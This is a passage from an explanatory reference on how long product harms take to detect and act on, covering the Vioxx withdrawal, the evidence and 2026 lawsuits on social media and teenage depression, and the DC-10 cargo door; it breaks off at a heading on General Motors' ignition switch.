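Merck generally replied that such studies were flawed and that only a randomised trial could settle the matter. The objection was reasonable, because doctors tended to give Vioxx to patients with delicate stomachs, who may also have been frailer in other ways. But Merck was in the best position to run the trial. Tennessee's Medicaid patients had about 11.6 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. At that rate, the formula used earlier for broken hips gives about 2,000 person-years in each arm to detect a doubling of the risk. A one-year trial with half as many people as Merck had already recruited for VIGOR would have been large enough. Detecting a 43% increase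 would have taken about 8,900 person-years in each arm. Doctors might have hesitated to enrol people with heart disease in such a trial, but they were already prescribing Vioxx to these patients.

Langton and colleagues report that Merck faxed a letter to Australian doctors on 7 September 2004 to reassure them that Vioxx was safe for the heart. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide three weeks later.

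### A trial about bowel polyps

Merck withdrew Vioxx because of APPROVe, a trial of a possible new use for the drug: stopping polyps from growing back in the bowel. The trial began in February 2000, according to ViCBiostat's *Drug Safety and Vioxx® Controversy*, and about 2,600 people took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for up to three years. An outside safety board, which checked the results at intervals, found in September 2004 that 3.5% of the Vioxx group had had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of the placebo group. That is 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 3 to 28.

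This time, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the result. Merck announced the withdrawal without an FDA order on 30 September, about a week after hearing from the board. Once the company accepted the evidence, it acted faster than the FAA had after the Lion Air crash.

Merck said that the risk increased only after 18 months of treatment, which would have meant that most users were safe. It later admitted an error in the statistics behind this claim, and in 2006 the journal that had published APPROVe removed the claim from the article. The earlier trials didn't support it either. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 2.33 in trials shorter than six months and 2.17 in longer ones (Walling, 2005, *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*).

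### When the harm became detectable

Two groups later reanalyzed Merck's trials to find out when the evidence of harm had become strong enough to act on. Jüni and colleagues combined the results of 18 trials, adding each as it became available. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

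This result depends heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. With all the trials included, the relative risk was 2.93 in comparisons with naproxen but only 1.04 in comparisons with a placebo. Someone who believed that naproxen prevents heart attacks could therefore still have doubted that Vioxx causes them. But most of the placebo comparisons were short and produced few heart attacks. The confidence interval for the 1.04 ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so these trials could not rule out a tripled risk.

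Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. They obtained the data through lawsuits against Merck and pooled 30 trials with 20,152 patients, counting deaths from any cause as well as heart attacks, strokes and other clots. Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009) reports that patients on Vioxx had 35% more of these events than those on placebo by June 2001, and 43% more by September 2004. The June 2001 figure only just reached statistical significance, with a confidence interval that started at 1.00. Because Ross and colleagues tested the data at several dates, a sequential method would have required stronger evidence. The evidence was more convincing by April 2002, when the interval was 1.07 to 1.80.

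Merck told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". HealthDay reports that everyone who wrote the analysis had worked as a consultant for people suing Merck. In November 2004 Merck's chief executive had testified to the Senate that the combined trials before APPROVe showed no difference between Vioxx and a placebo in confirmed heart problems. Merck counted only cases that a panel of experts had confirmed, while Ross and colleagues included every case that a trial doctor had reported. Their count must include some mistakes and some unrelated deaths. But the doctors did not know who was taking Vioxx, so such errors should have been about equally common in both groups, which would make a real difference harder to see.

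Time to signal was therefore between 19 months, if we accept the naproxen comparisons, and 25 months, if we require a comparison with placebo. Response lag was between 39 and 45 months. For the 737 MAX, time to signal was about 17 months and response lag about four. The evidence against Vioxx took only a little longer to appear, and nearly all the extra delay came afterwards, while Merck and its critics argued about what the evidence meant. About three-quarters of US prescriptions for Vioxx, 81 million out of 107 million, date from after 2000.

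Merck's internal documents suggest that some of its staff took the danger seriously at the time. After the withdrawal, the *Wall Street Journal* published emails in which a senior researcher had written that the heart risk was "clearly there". A training document for sales staff on answering doctors' difficult questions was titled "Dodge Ball Vioxx". A former judge hired by Merck's board to investigate concluded in 2006 that executives had acted in good faith. They may well have believed the naproxen theory, which also served Merck's financial interests.

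### How many people Vioxx injured

Graham told the Senate in November 2004 that between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans had had a heart attack or stroke because of Vioxx, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2005). He estimated that as many as 55,000 may have died, according to Scientific American's *Avoiding Another Vioxx*. The Kaiser study he and his colleagues published in 2005 gives a similar range of 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease.

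The estimate comes from multiplying the number of users by their background risk and by the extra risk found in trials, without counting actual cases. A rough version of the calculation shows how uncertain the result is. If each prescription lasted a month, Americans took Vioxx for about 8.9 million person-years. Using Jüni and colleagues' final relative risk of 2.24, the drug adds 1.24 heart attacks for every one that would have happened anyway. In Merck's trials, the typical comparison group had 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, which implies about 16,000 extra cases nationwide. The Tennessee rate of 11.6 gives about 128,000. Real users were less healthy than trial patients, so the true figure is probably well above 16,000. But Tennessee's Medicaid patients may have been less healthy than the average user. A lower relative risk, such as Ross and colleagues' 1.43, would reduce both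 numbers by about two-thirds.

Some larger estimates are much less reliable. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a potential 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That figure applies APPROVe's 16 extra cases per 1,000 to all 80 million people who ever took the drug. But APPROVe's patients took it for up to three years, while American users took it for roughly five months on average, based on 107 million prescriptions for about 20 million people.

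### What it cost Merck

Merck's shares fell by 27% on the day of the withdrawal, which cut its market value by about $27 billion. That is more than ten times the drug's yearly sales of $2.5 billion, and far above the average losses in the recall studies described earlier. Investors evidently expected many lawsuits.

Merck did better in court than many had feared. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to Carol Ernst, whose husband had died while taking Vioxx. State law capped the award at about $26 million, and an appeals court later overturned it. Merck fought every case separately and won four of five federal trials and seven of 11 state trials, Chemistry World reports. Merck says courts dismissed another 5,000 cases before trial. Plaintiffs had difficulty proving that Vioxx had caused their injuries. To prove it by statistics alone, they needed a relative risk above 2, but estimates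 varied from 2.3 in Jüni and colleagues' analysis to about 1.8 in APPROVe and 1.4 in Ross and colleagues' analysis.

On 9 November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining claims. Claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke and had received at least 30 pills, but they didn't have to show that Vioxx was the cause. If Graham's range is right, the settlement works out to $35,000 to $55,000 for each person the drug injured. Boeing's fund for the families of crash victims averages $1.3 million per death. The comparison is rough, because many of Merck's victims survived and Boeing has also paid families in other ways.

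By then, Merck's shares were worth more than before the withdrawal. The company later paid $950 million to settle criminal and civil charges over its marketing of the drug, and $830 million to investors who said it had misled them. Most of the payments came eight to 17 years after the launch, so a firm deciding in 1999 whether to run a longer trial would have discounted them heavily.

### Could medical records have revealed it sooner?

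Vioxx became the standard test case for methods that search medical records for drug injuries. Those records include heart attacks that nobody blamed on a drug.

Brownstein and colleagues used the simplest data, monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals. They used 1997 and 1998 as a baseline and set an alarm that would go off by mistake about once every 50 months. It first went off in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx launched. Admissions were 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale and returned to normal within about a month of its withdrawal.

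Vioxx can't explain a rise that large, although the timing is striking. In 2001, its peak year, about 2.1 million Americans were taking it at any one time. Even assuming Tennessee's high background rate and a relative risk of 2.24, it would have caused about 30,000 extra heart attacks that year, or 3% of the national total. Cardiologists also adopted a broader definition of a heart attack in 2000, based on a more sensitive blood test, which may account for some of the increase. There was also about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm in the first year of monitoring, since one was expected every 50 months.

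Patadia and colleagues had better data because they could see who was taking the drug. They combined databases covering 30 million people in four European countries and found that a strong signal had appeared by the third quarter of 2000, with a relative risk of 4.5 that later settled at around 2. They did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, so the early figure may partly reflect which patients received Vioxx first. They also note that analysts working at the time would have had to wait another six months to a year for the data.

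Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied two methods to the records of British family doctors. The first compared 3,218 patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar Vioxx users who had not, and revealed the risk after three years. The second, a case-crossover study, compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, so lasting differences in health or habits between patients couldn't distort the result. It produced a signal after two years, with a relative risk of 3.9. But this method can make a harmless new drug look dangerous. If more people are taking the drug every month, patients are more likely to be using it just before a heart attack than a year earlier. A Danish study that used a related method designed to correct for such trends found a signal after 18 months, while a conventional comparison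 took three and a half years.

| Evidence | First signal, in months after launch |
|---|---|
| Boston hospital admissions (Brownstein and colleagues) | 8 |
| European health records (Patadia and colleagues) | 14–16 |
| Merck's trials, any comparison drug (Jüni and colleagues) | 19 |
| British records, case-crossover (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | 24 |
| Merck's trials, placebo only (Ross and colleagues) | 25 |
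| British records, users with and without an event (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | 36 |
| *Withdrawal* | *64* |
| Voluntary reports worldwide (Patadia and colleagues) | 65–67 |

The researchers in all the record studies had the advantage of knowing which drug and which injury to examine. Even so, Merck would have found it hard to explain away a signal from the records in 2000 or 2001 as an effect of naproxen, because these studies did not use naproxen as the comparison.

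### The 2007 law and Sentinel

Graham also told the Senate that the FDA was "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*. The FDA then commissioned a review from the Institute of Medicine, which made 25 recommendations in 2006 (Pray and Robinson, *Challenges for the FDA*, 2007). A year later Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. In *Drug Safety Reform at the FDA* (2007), McClellan, a former head of the agency, describes the Vioxx withdrawal as a key incident behind the push for reform.

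The law addressed several of the steps that had failed. It let the FDA order companies to study suspected dangers after approval and to change labels, instead of negotiating the changes. It also required companies to publish the results of many trials, so that outsiders would no longer need a lawsuit to do what Ross and colleagues did. It required the FDA to build a system for searching medical records, with access to data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012.

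The FDA launched that system, Sentinel, in May 2008. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records and run the agency's queries on them, which protects patients' privacy. Patadia and colleagues report that Sentinel's database covered 178 million people by 2016. A system that size would have collected enough data on Vioxx almost immediately. Using the sequential test described earlier, an analyst needs about 29 expected heart attacks to detect a 50% increase in risk. At Tennessee's rate, that takes 2,500 person-years of data, and Americans took Vioxx for about 400,000 person-years in 1999 alone. The remaining delay would have come from waiting for the records and checking that Vioxx users weren't already less healthy.

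But Sentinel is still used mainly to check dangers that someone already suspects. When the pilot version covered 110 million people, The Scientist reported that the FDA had used it only for this, not to find new dangers. Sentinel's analysts have since adopted a method that scans thousands of diagnoses at once.

It can do that job well. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it used the pilot system to compare the drug with warfarin, the older alternative, and found no higher rate of bleeding. Doctors had probably been more likely to report bleeding because the drug was new.

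Sentinel was less useful for montelukast, an asthma drug that patients had linked to nightmares, depression and suicidal thoughts. A Sentinel study found no increase in serious psychiatric problems compared with people using steroid inhalers. In 2020 the FDA still gave the drug its strongest warning, relying largely on reports from patients and doctors. Hospitals record almost all heart attacks that people survive, but a teenager who starts sleeping badly and feeling low may never see a doctor.

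## Social media and adolescent mental health

Researchers who study social media can learn little from hospital records, so they rely mostly on what teenagers say about their own moods and habits. After more than a decade of studies, researchers still disagree about whether the platforms have made adolescents more depressed. Courts and governments have acted despite this disagreement. In August 2026 Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram and promised to pay US states up to $17 billion.

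### Competing for attention

Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer, and they compete for teenagers' limited free time. Critics blame this competition for infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, frequent notifications, public like counts, and algorithms that choose whatever is most likely to keep each user watching. Companies also copy each other's successful features. Instagram added disappearing "Stories" in 2016, three years after Snapchat, and responded to TikTok's short videos with Reels in 2020.

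A platform with no rivals would still profit from longer visits, so competition can't be the whole explanation. But it does make restraint more expensive. The terms of Meta's settlement reflect this collective action problem, which is described at the start of this reference. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the payment also depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap taking on equivalent duties.

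A safety shortcut is harder to identify here than in Boeing's case, because no US law required platforms to test new features on adolescents before releasing them, and an endless feed works as its designers intended. The closest equivalent is releasing such features to children without studying the effects, or stopping a study that finds harm.

### Why the harm is hard to measure

Depression is common among teenagers, whether or not social media causes any of it. In the US government's yearly survey of drug use and health, about 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds reported a major depressive episode in 2010, about 20% in 2021, and about 15% in 2024.

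Researchers also have few unexposed teenagers to study, because up to 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media, according to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory. Those who don't may differ in other ways, such as having stricter parents or fewer friends, so researchers mostly compare heavy users with lighter ones.

Teenagers are poor judges of how much they use social media. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their media use with logs from their devices, and found a correlation of 0.38 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). If the errors are random, a true correlation of 0.2 between social media use and depression would appear in a survey as about 0.08 (0.2 × 0.38). But if depressed teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, surveys could exaggerate the link.

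Social media companies have much better data than outside researchers. Their servers record how long each person stays and what they see, and the companies can switch a feature off for a random group of users. Outside researchers can rarely get these records or run these experiments. They usually study whole platforms, or "screen time" in general, which tells them little about whether autoplay or infinite scroll causes harm.

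### Small correlations and large risks

The best-known evidence that the harm is small is Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's 2019 paper *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, which used three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they count as well-being and what else they adjust for, so they can choose an analysis that gives the result they want. Orben and Przybylski instead ran a huge number of these analyses and looked at the full range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and regularly eating potatoes had an almost equally negative association with well-being.

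Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis mixed social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. When they looked at girls and social media alone, they found correlations of up to about 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variation.

Both percentages are small, but they can correspond to quite different risks. The table shows the risks each correlation would imply if half of teenagers were heavy users, scores for low mood followed a bell curve, and the worst-off 15% counted as depressed.

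| Correlation | Variation explained | Depressed, lighter users | Depressed, heavy users | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.4% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 10% | 20% | 1.9 |

A correlation of 0.2 would mean that heavy users are nearly twice as likely to be depressed, so dismissing it as "only 4%" is misleading. But neither row shows that social media is the cause, since lonely or unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

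Researchers who follow the same teenagers over time can check whether heavier social media use comes before mental health problems or after them. Two recent studies of this kind reached different results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from age 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above her own average, her depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. In a study published around the start of 2026, Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

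How teenagers use social media may matter more than how long they use it. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that total screen time at about age 10 did not predict suicidal behaviour among 4,285 American children. But children whose social media use became increasingly compulsive over the following years had about twice the risk of those whose use did not. Most studies of time spent on social media find a smaller effect, though compulsive use could also be an early symptom of distress.

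### When Facebook came to college

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two years. This gradual spread created something close to an experiment, which Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health. They then compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it.

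Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. The number of students reporting severe depression rose by about 7%, and the number reporting an anxiety disorder by about 20%.

This study is probably the best evidence that a social network harmed young people's mental health. Students did not choose when Facebook would reach their college, so reverse causation is unlikely. The study also captures effects on students who never joined but whose friends did. However, Facebook reached the more selective colleges first, and the result depends on assuming that mental health at early and late colleges would otherwise have changed in the same way. The students were also adults using a website that at first had no news feed, like button or phone app, so the effect on a 13-year-old using Instagram today could be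 smaller or much larger.

### Paying people to quit

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to use social media by randomly assigning people to stop. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid about half of a group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, which improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and other academics worked with Meta's researchers on a much larger experiment, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users. People who left for six weeks felt slightly better than those who left for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

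Most other experiments are too small to detect effects of this size. At the false-alarm rate and power used in the sleeping pill trial, a trial that measures mood needs about 15.7/d² people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.06 therefore requires about 4,400 people per group. A trial with 100 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, and few people on either side of the debate expect an effect that large from a few weeks away from Instagram.

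Reviews of these trials conflict. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Critics who reanalysed the studies found that very short breaks from social media tended to make people feel worse, perhaps because they missed the platforms, while breaks of a week or more tended to help. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of people who gave up social media completely and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

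Participants know they have quit social media, so some may feel better because they expect to. Studies without a comparison group are weaker still. In one from 2025, young adults who took a week off social media reported 25% fewer symptoms of depression, but they had chosen to take the break, and people who join a study while feeling low often improve anyway.

Few experiments involve adolescents. In a Danish trial of 89 families, parents reported that their children had fewer behavioural and emotional problems after two weeks with almost no leisure screen time. The improvement was large, about half a standard deviation, but the trial restricted all leisure screen use, not just social media, and the parents who rated the results had also enforced the rules. Orben and Dan Lewer have designed a much larger trial in Bradford, England, that limits social media for whole school year groups, so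 that friends cut down together.

### The case that the harm is large

Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage depression. The rise began in the early 2010s, as teenagers were getting smartphones. It was steepest among girls, who spend more time on social media than boys, and similar increases appeared in several other English-speaking countries and in Scandinavia. The US suicide rate among 10- to 24-year-olds rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, so greater willingness to talk about depression can't account for all of it.

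On this view, experiments understate the harm because they ask individuals to leave while their friends stay. A girl who quits Instagram alone escapes the comparisons that made her unhappy, but she may also miss parties and jokes. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok alone for four weeks, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave. People may therefore keep using a product they wish did not exist, and their choices then give its maker no reason to change it.

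Averages may also hide serious harm to a minority. If social media has no effect on nine girls in ten but makes the tenth badly depressed, the average effect will look small. Some harms can be identified without statistics, such as adults sexually exploiting children through the platforms.

### The case that it is small or unproven

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* and argued that most studies find no effect, small effects or mixed ones. Many other things changed in the early 2010s, so the fact that social media use and teenagers' mental health problems rose together is weak evidence that one caused the other. American doctors also began screening more teenagers for depression, and hospitals changed how they recorded self-harm, which accounts for part of the apparent increase. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared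 Facebook's spread through 72 countries with surveys of nearly a million people and found no sign that well-being fell as Facebook spread. The study covered everyone aged 15 and over, so it can't rule out harm to young girls, but if social media were harmful everywhere, we would expect some sign of it in the surveys.

Even the studies that find harm leave most of the rise unexplained. If mood follows a bell curve, an increase in depression from 8% to 20% means the average teenager's mood worsened by about 0.56 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues found an effect of 0.085 standard deviations, about 15% of that. Odgers worries that blaming social media will draw money and attention away from other causes and from treatment. Some teenagers, especially those who are isolated or gay in an unwelcoming town, also get support online that they can't find nearby.

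In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The committee thought some features could harm some young people, and it did not conclude that social media is safe.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If an effect of 0.085 standard deviations applied to all of the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17, it would raise the share with depression from 15% to 17%, or about half a million more teenagers. The evidence comes mostly from adults, but it is good enough to take harm on that scale seriously. It doesn't support the claim that social media caused most of the increase in depression, because an effect of that size is too small.

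### What Meta found out

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company, which soon renamed itself Meta, replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It also said that, of 12 problems, body image was the only one where more struggling girls said Instagram hurt than said it helped.

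The slide is weaker evidence of harm than the headlines implied, because girls can't know how they would have felt without Instagram. But the documents did show the public that Meta's own staff were worried.

Meta also had stronger evidence. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, it worked with the research firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the work and did not publish it, so outsiders learned of the finding five years later, through a lawsuit. The company says the method was flawed because participants' expectations could have produced the result. That criticism is fair and applies to nearly all such experiments, but Meta was better placed than anyone else to run a larger one.

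According to documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published, Meta tested hiding like counts after teenagers said the counts made them anxious. Staff saw no change in overall measures of well-being. The 2026 settlement nevertheless bans Meta from showing like counts to users under 18.

The states also accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting a "Take a Break" reminder that few teenagers used, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Allegations like this concern what a company told the public, so a state can prove deception in court without proving that social media raised the national rate of depression.

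### Two verdicts and a settlement

In the first verdict, on 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). The case covered sexual exploitation as well as mental health. In August a judge in the same case ruled that Meta was a public nuisance (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026) and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026).

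The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided the harder question of whether social media had injured a particular person. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, and awarded $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

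Statistics alone would probably not have won her case. With the relative risks in the table above, social media would account for 18% or 47% of depression among heavy users, and the usual standard requires more than 50%. The jury could instead consider her own history, including when she started using the apps and how she used them. Such evidence can be persuasive, but it is hard to tell from one girl's history whether she became depressed because she used Instagram so much or the other way round.

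In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July. Thousands of similar cases are waiting, but few have reached a jury. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in early November, when Snap followed the other companies in settling with both plaintiffs (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Settling lets companies avoid the risk of a large award, but it leaves the question of causation unresolved.

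The largest case ended the same way. According to Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026), Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August, little more than a week into a federal trial, without admitting wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

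Besides the daily limit, Meta must block teenagers' access between midnight and 6am unless a parent lifts the block, offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes. Most duties last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and an independent auditor will check compliance.

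These changes are real, but much of the product stays the same. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix). Florida refused to join because its attorney general considered the terms too weak (Newsday). The $17 billion is also less of a burden for Meta than it sounds. Spread over ten years, it comes to $1.7 billion a year, about 1% of the company's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

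### Australia's ban

Australia had already gone further before either verdict. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and the law took effect on 10 December 2025. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have since moved towards similar laws.

The early results of Australia's social media ban for under-16s are poor. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents said they had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

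A study by eSafety, Australia's internet regulator, found much the same. The share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). But most 10- to 15-year-olds were using social media as often as before, and their parents knew less about it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026)). The regulator blamed the companies for weak age checks. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. Teenagers also get around drinking ages, but these may still delay when they start drinking.

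Both studies measured use, not mental health, and weak enforcement will make any effect on mental health very hard to detect. Suppose the ban makes one child in ten quit, and quitting improves that child's mood by 0.1 standard deviations. The average improvement across all children is then 0.01 standard deviations, and by the formula above researchers would need about 157,000 children in each group to detect it. If later studies find no improvement, they will have shown that this ban failed, not that social media is harmless. Restricting access may not be the best approach either. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter just as much.

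### Acting before researchers agree

How long the harm took to detect depends on what counts as enough evidence. Braghieri and colleagues used surveys that students had completed by 2008, four years after Facebook launched. If their result counts as the signal, time to signal was at most four years, and most of the delay came from nobody doing the analysis until much later. If the signal has to be a convincing trial in adolescents, there still isn't one, and the response came first. Either way, teenagers had been using Instagram for about 16 years when Meta agreed to the limits.

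Internal documents and personal stories filled the gap, giving officials and the public something specific to react to, as a crash does for an aircraft regulator. But they are much less reliable than a flight recorder. If about 15% of American teenagers are depressed and nearly all use social media, there are more than three million depressed users even if the platforms do no harm, and lawyers can find thousands of sincere and terrible stories among them. Israel's influenza vaccinations were similarly interrupted by deaths that the vaccine had not caused.

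Company documents are better evidence, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product. They are especially good evidence of what executives knew and whether they misled the public. The New Mexico verdict is therefore better supported than the one in Los Angeles. Punishing a company for concealing what it knows gives it a reason to be honest, even if the danger later turns out to be modest. But it also gives companies another reason not to look for harm, since Meta's own studies became exhibits against it.

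Whether acting early was a mistake also depends on the remedy. Modest evidence is enough to justify blocking teenagers from Instagram between midnight and 6am, because the block takes little away from them and probably helps them sleep, and a parent can lift it. A national ban needs stronger evidence than anyone had in 2024, because it takes away more, including contact with friends and support for isolated teenagers, and checking everyone's age reduces privacy. Jackson reports that some lawyers argue the US Constitution's protection of free speech would have stopped a court or legislature from imposing parts of Meta's settlement.

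Governments could also have used these measures to settle the scientific question. If Meta introduced the daily limit in a randomly chosen half of the states six months before the rest, researchers could compare teenagers' mental health between the halves, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. The settlement instead sets one deadline for every state that signed. Its auditor can use Meta's raw data only to check compliance. JURIST reports that the public will see only summaries of the findings.

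## Cases that do not fit the pattern

The 737 MAX, Vioxx and social media roughly fit the pattern. Once the evidence was clear, the FAA took about four months to ground the MAX, and Merck took more than three years to withdraw Vioxx. Researchers are still arguing about social media. Four older cases fit less well. An aircraft door and a car's ignition switch failed visibly, but companies and regulators were slow to fix them. Two drugs caused injuries that went unnoticed for a long time, but US regulators acted within months once somebody found the connection.

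### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off at about 12,000 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down. Cables to the tail and engines ran through the floor beams, and all but one of the cables on the left side broke. The pilots managed to land, and nobody died.

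The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, quickly understood what was wrong. In factory tests, about 120 pounds of force on the outside handle made the door look closed even though its locking pins were not engaged. The mechanism could also bend enough to give the pilots a false indication that the door was safe. In *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), issued 24 days after the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a door that could not appear locked unless it was, and vents between the cabin and the hold so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse.

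The FAA's western office had already started work on a compulsory order. According to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019), the head of the agency then spoke with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and the two men agreed that a far-reaching order was unnecessary. The company relied on service bulletins, which recommend repairs to airlines but don't require them. An engineer at Convair, a subcontractor on the aircraft, warned in a memo that he expected DC-10s to crash unless the design changed. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's managers did not pass on the warning because they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew.

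On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after leaving Paris, according to BEA's *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, a summary by the French investigators. All 346 people on board died. Factory records listed all three of the voluntary repairs as done on this aircraft, but workers had not completed one of them.

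Three days later the FAA ordered airlines to modify the doors. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) describes this as the agency's first mandatory action on the problem and criticizes it for still falling short of the 1972 request. Since October 1973, McDonnell Douglas had offered a design that met the request, but only through another voluntary bulletin. The FAA had to amend its order four times by the end of 1975 (FAA, *74-08-04 McDonnell Douglas*, 1975).

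The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, so the time to signal was ten months. The response lag was almost 21 months, nearly five times as long as for the MAX, even though the NTSB had publicly described both the fault and the remedy.

### General Motors' ignition switch

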